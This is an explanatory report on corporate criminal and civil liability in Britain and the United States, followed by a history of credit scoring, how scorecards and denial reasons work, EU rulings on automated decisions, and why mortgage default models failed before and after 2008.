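The newest British rule is harsher than the American one in one respect. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that prosecutors need not show any intention to benefit the company, so a manager who embezzles from it could in theory make it guilty of fraud against itself. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) also warns that a company may be liable when it is the victim. Slaughter and May doubt that prosecutors would consider such a case in the public interest, but the company would still depend on their restraint.

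Prosecutors have used these powers sparingly. They brought their first case under the 2017 tax offence in August 2025, against a Stockport accountancy firm, according to Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025). By May 2026 they had brought none under the 2023 senior-manager test. Nearly a year after the fraud offence began, the law firm Trowers & Hamlins found no reported prosecutions or settlements, and Clifford Chance (2026) described new corporate investigations as relatively few. The newest offences need more time to produce cases, because they cover only conduct after they took effect and corporate cases are slow. Ultra Electronics reported suspected corruption to the authorities in 2018, and in 2026 it agreed to pay a £10 million penalty for failing to prevent bribery. New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) counts this as only the twelfth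 British deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company pays and reforms and prosecutors suspend the charge.

Of these rules, the manslaughter Act would adapt best to decisions made by software. If a badly tested program killed someone, the jury could look at how managers had organised its testing and use. Fraud prosecutors would have more trouble, because the offence of failing to prevent fraud requires someone to have committed fraud, and a program can't do so because it is not a legal person.

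### How an American court sets the fine

American judges had little guidance on how much to fine a company until 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing rules for federal courts, published guidelines for organisations. The court starts with a base fine, which is the largest of a figure from a table of offences, the company's gain, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It then calculates a culpability score, starting from 5. The score rises for factors such as the involvement of senior people in a large firm, earlier offences or obstruction of justice. It falls if the firm had an effective compliance programme, meaning an organised effort to prevent and detect crime by its staff, or if it reported the crime and cooperated. The score sets the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine.

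With a base fine of $10 million, the arithmetic looks like this.

| The company | Score | Multipliers | Range of fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added or subtracted | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10–20 million |
| Had an effective compliance programme | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| Reported itself promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |
| Has 5,000 employees, and senior people took part | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2.0 to 4.0 | $20–40 million |

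The compliance credit is therefore worth $6 million at the bottom of the range and $12 million at the top. To earn it, a company needs written standards, board oversight, training, audits, a way for staff to report wrongdoing without fear, consistent discipline, and repairs after something goes wrong. It generally loses the credit if senior people took part in the crime or if it delayed telling the authorities.

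According to the Sentencing Commission's 2022 review of the guidelines' first thirty years, only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received the credit for an effective compliance programme. About nine in ten of those sentenced had no compliance programme at all.

The guidelines look like a failure by these numbers, which leave out many of the companies that mattered most. Most sentenced organisations are small businesses. Large ones usually negotiate with prosecutors and never reach a sentencing judge, as Boeing did in 2021. Prosecutors became warier of convicting big firms after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accountants of the failed energy company Enron. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, most of its staff had lost their jobs. The railroad's complaint about punishing the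 innocent had proved true of employees as well as shareholders. Prosecutors now weigh a firm's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, so the programme can help a company far more than the eleven credits suggest. It is hard to say how much more, because prosecutors make these decisions in private.

### The people in charge

Fines come out of the company's money, so reformers have also tried to reach the people who run it.

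Shareholders can sue directors for failing to watch over the company. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could trust their employees until something aroused suspicion. Caremark, a health care company, later paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and its shareholders sued the board. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement of that suit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting wrongdoing to them. Only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable. Allen thought such a claim was possibly the hardest in company law for a plaintiff to win, and for two decades most of these suits failed at the outset.

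The case against Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, shows what shareholders need for such a suit to proceed. Three people died in 2015 after the company's products spread listeria. Shareholders found that the board had no committee for food safety and did not regularly discuss it, although the company made only food. The Delaware Supreme Court let their case proceed in 2019. In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled in another case that senior officers also owe a duty of oversight. The board of a company whose main product depends on an AI model would be in the same position as Blue Bell's if it received no regular reports on how the model behaved. Any damages from these shareholder suits go to the company, and the people harmed by its products have to bring their own claims.

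Criminal law can reach executives more directly. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. Park asked his staff about Baltimore, and they told him a vice-president was dealing with it. When inspectors returned in 1972, they still found signs of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. A jury convicted him on five counts, and he was fined a total of $250.

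The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975. Prosecutors did not have to show that Park had known about the rats that season or had done anything wrong himself. It was enough that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, though he could have defended himself by proving that he was powerless to do so. Acme and Tesco were both grocery chains with long lines of supervision, but Tesco was acquitted because of that structure, while Park was convicted partly because he was at the top of Acme's.

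Park's case concerned food and drug law, where a first offence is a misdemeanour, and judges have not extended the rule to corporate crime in general. But after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two owners of an Iowa egg business received three-month jail terms under it, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Defenders of the rule think a few such cases make executives ask better questions. Opponents apply Hasnas's objection to individuals, because the rule can send people to jail for offences they didn't know about.

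### Companies with nothing to take

Fines and damages awards depend on the company's ability to pay them. Limited liability lets a business place its dangerous work in a company that owns very little. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A firm with $10,000 has no financial reason to spend $20,000 preventing a million-dollar accident.

William Carlton held shares in ten New York taxi companies, each owning two cabs and carrying the minimum insurance of $10,000. One of the cabs ran down a man named Walkovszky, who tried to recover damages from Carlton personally. In 1966 New York's highest court ruled that Carlton was not personally liable merely because the companies were thinly funded. The majority held that incorporating to avoid liability was lawful, and that if $10,000 was too little, the legislature should raise the minimum. A dissenting judge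 thought that owners who deliberately drained a company of assets should answer for the injuries it caused.

Courts sometimes *pierce the corporate veil*, making the owners pay the company's debts. They usually want evidence of fraud, or of owners treating the company's money as their own. In 1991 Robert Thompson, a law professor, examined some 1,600 American decisions and found that judges had pierced the veil in about 40% of them. They did so only with close corporations or corporate groups, and never held the shareholders of a publicly traded company liable. They were also less willing to help accident victims than creditors with contracts, which is odd because lenders, unlike accident victims, can ask for a guarantee beforehand.

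English judges found another way to reach parent companies. In 1990 the Court of Appeal let the mining group Cape use subsidiaries to shield its parent company from American asbestos liabilities. In 2012 the same court made Cape pay a man who had worked for one of its English subsidiaries. It held, without piercing the corporate veil, that the parent owed him its own duty of care because it knew about asbestos and had taken charge of health policy. In 2019 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to Zambian villagers' claims over pollution from a mine. The approach is sound in principle but gives parents a reason to stay out of their subsidiaries' safety decisions.

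Legislators can avoid all this by demanding money or insurance in advance. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress required tanker owners to prove that they could pay for a spill in American waters. The mutual clubs that insure most of the world's shipping refused to provide that proof, because claimants could then have sued them directly. New specialist insurers were set up to provide it, and the tankers kept sailing. An insurer may also check on the firm it covers, because its own money is at stake, but it can instead refuse the risk, as American insurers largely did when they excluded pollution from ordinary business policies a few years before the spill.

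The same weakness would undermine proposals to make AI systems legal persons. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Simon Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* objects that if a car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured person to claim from the car, which owns nothing. The paper recommends that the law require financial security for potential harms, as Congress did of the tanker owners.

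### Is compliance cosmetic?

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, made the best-known case against compliance programmes in 2003. She argued that judges and prosecutors can easily see whether a firm has a code of conduct, a training course and a hotline, but not whether these change anyone's behaviour. If the law rewards the visible parts, firms will buy them as cheaply as they can, creating what Lord Reid called a paper scheme. The people selling compliance services will also lobby for more of these parts.

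The American bank Wells Fargo had ethics training and rules against opening accounts without customers' consent, and over about five years it dismissed some 5,300 employees for breaking those rules. But it treated each one as a bad employee and kept the sales targets that had driven staff to open the accounts. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman give the most careful defence, starting from the rule in *New York Central*. If a company is guilty whenever an employee is, investigating its own staff produces evidence against it, so it may do better not to look. Reducing penalties for firms that investigate and report what they find removes that disincentive. On this view, the five points for self-reporting matter more than the three for having a programme, because only the company's own disclosure proves that its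 programme found something.

Evidence on whether the programmes reduce crime is thin and not encouraging. In 2002, Marie McKendall and colleagues compared large American firms' ethics programmes with their workplace safety violations and found no sign that firms with more elaborate programmes broke the law less. Firms with bad records may have been more likely to build programmes, which would hide a real benefit. The Sentencing Commission's finding that nine in ten sentenced organisations had no programme gives defenders of the programmes weaker support than it seems to, because many of those organisations were small firms that would never have had one.

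Krawiec seems right about compliance programmes that a firm can show to a judge without showing any results. Her argument is weaker where someone outside the firm keeps checking, as with Ultra Electronics, which must now report to prosecutors for three years on how well its programme is working.

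## How did credit scores come to decide who gets a loan?

Under company law, courts look for a person inside the firm whose act or neglect can count as the firm's own. Over about forty years, American lenders removed that person from most consumer loan decisions.

Before credit scoring, a loan officer read each application and relied on experience to judge it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), officers often set applicants a series of hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and might reject someone who failed the first without weighing the rest of the file. Two officers at the same bank could reach opposite decisions on the same facts. But an officer might also notice that a debt in the file belonged to somebody else.

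Large shops and finance companies began scoring applicants in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the biggest banks and card issuers were doing the same. Each lender built its model mainly from its own customers' records, because credit bureaus were still largely local and held little information on each person. Scoring appealed to lenders because, although a model is expensive to build, scoring a few million applications costs little more than scoring a few hundred. Lenders could therefore offer small loans to millions of people they would never meet.

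By the late 1980s three national agencies had replaced most of the local bureaus, and lenders could judge strangers by buying ready-made scores that other companies had worked out from the agencies' files. The first two widely sold scores were the MDS Bankruptcy Score, introduced in 1987, and an early version of what Americans now call the FICO score, from the Fair Isaac Corporation. A FICO score usually runs from 300 to 850 and ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on any debt in the next 18 to 24 months.

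Credit scores came to mortgages last. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy home loans from lenders, recommended the bureau scores in the mid-1990s and then introduced automated underwriting, software that decides whether an application meets lending standards. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) traces it to the refinancing boom of 1992 and 1993, when loans took two months on average to close, and to research on racial discrimination that made policymakers want more objective decisions. Freddie Mac's program, Loan Prospector, handled 40,000 loans in 1995, its first year, and 40,000 applications a day by 2003. It rated each application "accept" or "caution", and a person had to review those rated "caution". Lenders could still lend to whomever they liked, but those who wanted to sell their mortgages had a strong reason to follow the buyer's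 software.

### How a scorecard works

A model builder starts with records of past borrowers, sorted into those who repaid and those who defaulted. The traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 defaulters. The builder tests hundreds of facts about these people, keeps the eight to fifteen that together best predict default, and divides each into ranges. The builder then uses a statistical method called logistic regression to assign points to each range, and an applicant's score is the sum of their points. Before using the model, the builder tests it on borrowers whose records were not used to build it.

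The points measure odds, meaning the number of borrowers expected to repay for each one who defaults. Suppose a lender wants 600 points to mean odds of 50 to 1, and every extra 20 points to double the odds. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, about 0.693, to their natural logarithm, so each unit of the logarithm must be worth 20 ÷ 0.693, or 28.85 points. Then 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 gives the starting point, 487.1:

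score = 487.1 + 28.85 × ln(odds)

The odds of repayment double twice between a score of 600 and a score of 640, where they reach 200 to 1, or about 5 defaults in every thousand loans. At 560 the odds are 12.5 to 1, or about 74 defaults in every thousand.

Here is a small invented scorecard on that scale.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past five years | None 140; one 118; two or more 95 |
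| Share of card limits in use | Under 30% 130; 30–60% 117; over 60% 104 |
| Age of oldest account | Over 10 years 135; 2–10 years 120; under 2 years 100 |
| Applications for credit in the past year | None 124; one or two 118; three or more 98 |
| Time at current address | Two years or more 116; less 108 |

The self-employed decorator who missed two payments while she was in hospital uses 62% of her card limits, opened her first account eleven years ago, has applied for credit once this year and moved house fourteen months ago. She scores 95 + 104 + 135 + 118 + 108 = 560. Her long credit history makes up for some of the points she lost elsewhere, which a system of hurdles wouldn't have allowed. But the scorecard has no row for why she missed the payments, so a letter from the hospital wouldn't change her score.

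Someone at the lender, not the model, has to choose the cut-off that determines whether 560 is good enough, and that is a business judgment. If a repaid loan earns $200 and a default costs $5,000, the lender breaks even when 25 loans are repaid for every default, which corresponds to a score of 580. A cautious lender might set the cut-off at 600, while one seeking market share might go below 580 and risk losing money on those loans. People still hold the decision right here, but they use it once for everybody and never see the decorator's file.

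### Reading the reasons off the lost points

American lenders owe a refused applicant the main reasons for the decision, and a scorecard lets them calculate those reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule, accepts two methods. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. With a cut-off of 600 and some more invented averages, the decorator's refusal looks like this:

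| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 95 | 128 | 113 |
| Share of card limits in use | 104 | 121 | 123 |
| Age of oldest account | 135 | 124 | 119 |
| Applications for credit | 118 | 116 | 115 |
| Time at address | 108 | 113 | 112 |
| Total | 560 | 602 | 582 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant loses 33 points on missed payments and 17 on card use. Compared with all applicants, she loses 18 and 19, so card use becomes the main reason. Both answers are lawful. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help anyone.

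A lender must accurately state the factors behind a denial, even those whose connection with repayment is hard to see, such as the age of the applicant's car. If an application passes the score and a person then turns it down, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If the score is borderline and a person decides, the reasons must come from both the score and that person's review. These rules stop a lender from scoring people on one factor and then citing a more respectable one.

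The notice is less useful for planning what to do next. If the decorator had used under 30% of her card limits, she would have scored 586 and still failed. A clean payment record would have taken her to 605. A notice that lists card use first is accurate, but it could lead her to fix the wrong thing.

This method depends on the score being a sum of points for each factor. If one factor changes the effect of another, an applicant doesn't lose a fixed number of points on each, so the lender has to estimate the reasons for its decision.

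### What American law required

Congress imposed its conditions in stages, when scoring was already spreading. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people the right to learn what a bureau's file contained about them and to dispute mistakes. Scoring made this right more valuable, because a false entry now went straight into the score with no one in between to question it. A 2003 amendment entitled people to a free copy of their file from each national agency every year.

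*Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Rohner, 1979) covers the first years of the second law. The Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and wrote into the statute the duty to give "specific reasons" for a refusal. Rohner thought this duty was probably the most fiercely contested part of the scheme.

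In an early case, Exxon refused credit to an unmarried woman named Carroll and gave no reason. When she asked, it replied that the credit bureau had little definite information about her. The court found this explanation inadequate. Rohner was uneasy about the ruling, since the regulation's own sample form let lenders tick a box marked "insufficient credit file". Carroll also argued that a question about dependents in Exxon's scoring system worked against unmarried people. She lost on that point because she had not shown any such effect. By 1979 no claim of this kind had succeeded, because applicants needed statistics that lenders held.

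The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B to carry out the Act, also had to say what counted as a proper scoring system. Its phrase was "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and its Federal Reserve report sets out four requirements:

1. The data must come from creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
2. The system's purpose must be to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business.
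3. The builders must develop and validate it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it to keep it predictive.

A lender that buys a model from outside still has to validate it on its own data. If the model meets the standard, the lender may use it to score people on their age, but may not count being 62 or older against them. No other protected characteristic may enter a scoring model.

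These rules were light. No official had to approve a model before a lender used it, and "periodically" could mean almost any interval, though builders typically re-estimate their models every couple of years. Still, the rules required validation of private decision software in the 1970s, with a written test that an examiner could apply. Regulators changed some of the American credit rules in 2025 and 2026.

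### Did the software choose better than people?

There were good arguments for both human and algorithmic underwriting. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), who study a 2016 move towards algorithmic underwriting in the riskier part of the mortgage market, point out that software is poor at handling soft information, such as an unusual income. But it may make fewer errors than people, and it is less exposed to conflicts of interest, such as those of a loan officer who earns commission.

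Freddie Mac tested its own program, Loan Prospector, on nearly 1,000 mortgages from 1993 and 1994 that it had bought from one large lender under an affordable housing scheme. Underwriters had already rated each loan. Researchers ran the 1995 version of the program on the same files, then checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. Gates and colleagues report these delinquency rates relative to the average for the whole group, which they set at 1.00.

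| 1995 software | Underwriters | Share of loans | Serious delinquency, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |

The underwriters and the software disagreed on almost half the loans, and when they did, the software was right far more often. The underwriters' ratings were almost no help in predicting which loans would go bad. Overall, the loans they approved went bad at 1.03 times the average rate, and those they flagged at 0.96 times. Loans the software flagged went bad nearly eight times as often as those it accepted.

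All three authors worked for Freddie Mac, which owned both the program and the data. The sample also includes only loans the lender had made. The lender must have had some reason to make the loans its underwriters flagged, so they were probably better than the flagged applications it refused, and nobody can know how the refused applicants would have done. That weakens the second row of the table but does much less harm to the comparison between the first and last rows. The underwriters had approved both of those groups, and the software still separated them into loans at 0.21 and loans at 1.75. One lender's files from one housing scheme are a narrow base, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

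Later versions of the program approved more people. The 1995 version accepted 45% of a set of loans from 1993 and 1994, and the 2000 version accepted 87% of the same loans. When Gates and colleagues ran the program on applications from 2002, the 1995 version accepted about 52% of low- and moderate-income households and the 2002 version accepted 83%. They present this as a benefit of better prediction, and some of it surely was, but a lender can also approve more people by accepting more risk. Among the 1993 and 1994 loans, those the 2000 version accepted had about 0.70 times the average delinquency, more than three times the figure for the smaller group the 1995 version accepted. Whether approvals rose because of better prediction or greater tolerance for risk mattered a great deal once house prices fell.

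### Race and the score

In 2003 Congress asked the Federal Reserve whether scoring harmed the groups that the 1974 Act protects. Lenders generally may not record an applicant's race, so researchers hadn't been able to find out. The Federal Reserve took 301,536 anonymous credit records from June 2003 and matched them to Social Security files that held race, sex and age. It then checked who had fallen seriously behind on payments by the end of 2004. It ranked the scores from 1 to 100, with 50 as the middle of the population.

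The average score was 54.8 for Asian Americans, 54.0 for non-Hispanic whites, 38.2 for Hispanics and 25.6 for Black Americans. Differences in age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood, including an estimate of income, accounted for more than half of the gap between Black and white people and about three quarters of that between Hispanic and white people.

If the scores had understated how reliable Black borrowers were, Black borrowers should have repaid better than white borrowers with the same score. They repaid somewhat worse, and differences in the type and price of their loans didn't explain it. To look for hidden proxies for race, the researchers built their own scoring model, choosing 19 factors out of 312, and then recalculated the points using only white people's records. If a factor had been earning its points by standing in for race, its weight should have changed. The scores hardly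 moved. Removing any single factor also shifted most groups' averages by a point or less.

Recent immigrants had a stronger complaint, because they repaid more reliably than their scores predicted. Their scores were too low because their American credit records were as short as those of much younger people. The Federal Reserve suggested that credit agencies might collect credit histories from immigrants' home countries.

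The study had no data on individual wealth or employment, never tested its model on a fresh sample, and covered a period when the economy was doing well. Scoring had been in use too long for the study to compare it with the loan officers who came before. It also found that at the same score, Black borrowers still paid higher interest rates than white borrowers, and Black and Hispanic people seemed to be turned down somewhat more often. Some of these differences could reflect income or savings that lenders see but credit files leave out, and some could reflect discrimination in the parts of lending still left to people.

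Even a score that predicts equally well for everyone passes on the effects of past unfairness. Black families had less wealth and more unemployment, which made it harder to pay on time, and their missed payments lowered their scores. American law mostly allows this. A practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can still be lawful if it has a sufficient business justification, such as predicting default, unless another model would work as well with less harm.

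### Europe's right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans solely automated decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU, the EU's highest court, treated the agency's score as such a decision and added that the ban applies even if people don't invoke it. SCHUFA therefore needed an exception, and the only candidate before the judges was a German statute on scoring. Like Regulation B, the statute requires a recognised statistical method, and it also forbids scoring people on their address alone. The German court that had referred the case doubted that this was enough, because the statute governs the use of a score but not its production. The CJEU sent that question back to the German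 court. If the statute was not enough, the agency would have been acting without any legal basis.

The American approach is almost the reverse. In the government's model refusal letter, reproduced on the site CustomsMobile, the lender tells the applicant that the reporting agency "played no part in our decision" and cannot give reasons for it. The lender must therefore have its own reasons, whatever it bought from the agency, whereas the European court feared that the lender would have none to give.

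The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified what a credit agency must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. When she asked the agency how it had reached this result, it said it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the information it supplied made her look like a very good risk. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

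The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because an ordinary person can't follow either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The decorator would then learn that a clean payment record would have got her the loan and that paying down her cards would not. This is more useful to her than the American list of reasons, but it takes more work to produce, and a lender could still pick the least embarrassing comparison.

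Companies, including SCHUFA, had been responding to such requests by claiming trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally defeat a request was therefore invalid. The approach is sensible but slow. CK had been refused by 2019 at the latest, and the 2025 judgment only told the Vienna court how to proceed.

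The underlying law may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission's draft would let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead, which would make automatic refusals much easier to justify. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that tracks them. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and now have to negotiate with the Parliament. As of mid-November 2026 the changes were still proposals, so the ban and both rulings remain in force.

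## Why did accurate credit models fail in the mortgage market?

In Freddie Mac's own test, its software was far better than human underwriters at picking out loans that would go bad. A decade later, statistical models badly underestimated how many American mortgages would default. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in the FDIC working paper *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tracked millions of mortgages for their first two years. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell 90 days behind or worse. About 3.5% of the home-purchase loans from 2004 defaulted in that time, compared with 11.8% of those from 2007.

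A lender can lose money using a model that still ranks borrowers correctly. On the invented scorecard in the last section, 50 borrowers with a score of 600 repaid for each one who defaulted. Suppose the odds of repayment fall to a quarter of their earlier level at every score. The order of the borrowers doesn't change, so a test of how well the model ranks them would show no problem. But a lender with a cut-off of 600 now gets only 12.5 repaid loans for each default among the people who just pass. With the earlier figures of $200 earned on a repaid loan and $5,000 lost on a default, the lender goes from making $5,000 per default in that group to losing $2,500.

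The odds of default can change because the economy changes, or because lenders choose borrowers differently once other people start relying on the model.

### What a loan file leaves out

Securitisation means pooling many loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. In 1997 lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. By 2006 the share was almost 85%.

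Investors see only what the lender records, such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, and whether the borrower proved her income. Economists call this hard information. A loan officer can also pick up soft information, which is difficult to write down or verify. She may suspect that an applicant's job is about to disappear, or that someone has inflated the valuation of the house. In the case of the self-employed decorator, the investors' data include her missed payments but not the officer's belief in her explanation.

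Collecting soft information costs money, and selling the loan removes most of the reason to spend it. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and five of them will default. Finding out which five costs $300 per applicant, or $30,000, and each default costs the loan's owner $20,000. A lender that keeps every loan spends $30,000 to save $100,000. A lender that sells 80% of its loans would save only $20,000 of its own money, so it stops checking. With these figures, checking loses money once the lender sells more than 70% of its loans, and that threshold would be lower if one counted the profit the lender gives up by refusing the five.

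Investors may well realise this and pay less for such loans. But they cannot tell a checked loan from an unchecked one with the same file, so they pay the same for both, and a lender that keeps checking earns nothing extra for it.

A model built on older loans underestimates defaults once loan officers stop screening applicants as carefully. Its default rates come from borrowers who were approved after loan officers had turned away the worst applicants, so later borrowers with the same recorded facts are a riskier group. Economists call this kind of problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that statistical patterns from the past can break down when people adapt to new rules or incentives. Trust in the models helped cause the decline in screening, because investors would hardly have bought mortgages from strangers without some belief that the recorded facts were enough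 to judge the risk.

### Subprime loans, 1997 to 2006

Rajan, Seru and Vig tested this explanation in *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), using securitised subprime mortgages from those ten years. The figures below are from the paper's 2009 draft, which used a database covering over 90% of such loans.

"The Failure of Models That Predict Failure" first tests whether lenders had stopped using soft information, meaning what they knew about a borrower that was not in the loan file. If lenders set interest rates partly on such information, the file should explain the rates poorly. In 1997 the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates, and by 2006 they explained almost half. Interest rates for people with the same score also became more alike, and did so faster at low scores, where a loan officer's private judgement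 had mattered most.

They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime mortgages, and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006. It predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. For 2006 loans, it underestimated the default rate by an average of 25.5 percentage points. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. The model also became worse at ranking borrowers by risk, as its predictions explained less and less of the variation in who defaulted.

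Several checks support this explanation. The errors on loans from 2003 onwards were larger when borrowers gave little proof of income, which left more for a loan officer to find out. A model built on low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 accurately predicted defaults on 1999 loans of the same kind, so the method worked while lenders still kept most of their loans. Rebuilding the model every year with the latest data cut the error for 2006 loans to 15.1 points, which is still very large.

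Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation. An owner who falls behind on payments can repay the loan by selling the house, but only if it is worth more than the loan. Gerardi, Willen and colleagues conclude in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* that looser lending standards alone cannot explain the rise in foreclosures, and that market participants had enough data to know that a large fall in prices would cause many more of them. Rajan and colleagues answer that their model was already failing on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were still rising. When they gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, about half of the error remained.

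Falling house prices and changed lending probably both contributed to the models' failure. The study's evidence on what caused the change in lending is weaker, because it had data on the share of loans sold across the whole market but not by each lender. Anything else that changed steadily between 1997 and 2006 could account for some of the remaining error.

### The argument over 620

A sharper test would compare similar borrowers whose loans were not equally easy to sell. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) thought they had found such a comparison at a credit score of 620. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised caution about borrowers below that score. Keys and colleagues argued that investors in subprime loans had adopted it as a rule of thumb, which made a loan to someone with 621 easier to sell than one to someone with 619.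 Borrowers just above and just below 620 are practically the same risk, so any difference in how often they default should come from what the lender did.

Keys and colleagues used more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little or no proof of income, there were about twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted 10% to 25% more often, although the borrowers had slightly better scores. With an average default rate of 5%, that is a difference of half a percentage point to just over one point. For borrowers with full paperwork, the number of loans jumped at 600 instead, and they found no difference in defaults there. That fits their argument, because full paperwork leaves a loan officer less to discover.

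Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (circulated from 2009, published in a journal in 2014), accept that defaults jump at 620 but reject the explanation. They cite a 1995 letter in which Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of borrowers scoring above 660, a comprehensive review of those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed review of those below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar instructions, and both companies wrote the cut-offs into their underwriting software. Lenders therefore had a direct reason to look harder at a borrower who scored 619, whether or not they meant to sell the loan.

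The database Keys and colleagues mainly used contained only loans lenders had sold, so it could not show whether the share sold rises at 620. Bubb and Kaufman's database also included loans lenders had kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%. The share sold hardly changed and, if anything, fell by 0.6 points. Among larger loans, which the two companies could not buy, the default rate jumped by 3.4 points, while the share sold rose by only 2 points, from about 81%.

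The two sides also disagreed about which loans to count. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), a companion paper, reports the opponents' objection that the pair had mixed loans for private investors with loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two separate markets. Bubb and Kaufman replied that 18% of the loans in their main sample had at different times belonged to both kinds of buyer. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, then used data on both sold and bank-held loans and found that securitisation did affect screening of subprime borrowers with little documentation, partly through how quickly lenders could sell the loans.

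Bubb and Kaufman's account of the 620 cut-off is more convincing, because the instructions to lenders were written down and the share of loans sold barely changes there in most of their data. Their finding removes one piece of evidence against securitisation, but it doesn't show that securitisation was harmless. The pattern that Rajan and colleagues found in interest rates doesn't depend on the 620 cut-off.

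The software was more likely to approve a borrower with a credit score of 620 outright and to send one with 619 to a person, who might ask about odd income or recent trouble and could refuse the loan. Among the people who got loans, those just below the cut-off defaulted less often than those just above it. This seems to conflict with Freddie Mac's test, in which underwriters' ratings were almost useless. One possible explanation is that people do better when they review only the files the software marks as doubtful and are told to look hard.

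### Failure without securitisation

If selling loans were the only problem, the models should have recovered after 2008, when private securitisation nearly vanished. The share of new first mortgages going into private pools fell from about 42% in 2006 to 2% in the first nine months of 2019.

For each year from 2004 to 2016, Kiefer and Mayock built a model on that year's mortgages and used it to predict defaults in every other year. They also tried giving the models perfect foresight, meaning the actual changes in house prices, interest rates and unemployment over the next two years, which no real lender could have known. The table shows some of the errors, with a minus sign where the model predicted too few defaults.

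| Model built on loans from | Predicting loans from | Perfect foresight? | Purchase loans | Refinanced loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | No | −37% | −52% |
| 2007 | 2006 | No | +47% | +113% |
| 2006 | 2007 | Yes | −12% | −32% |
| 2009 | 2015 | Yes | +42% | +52% |
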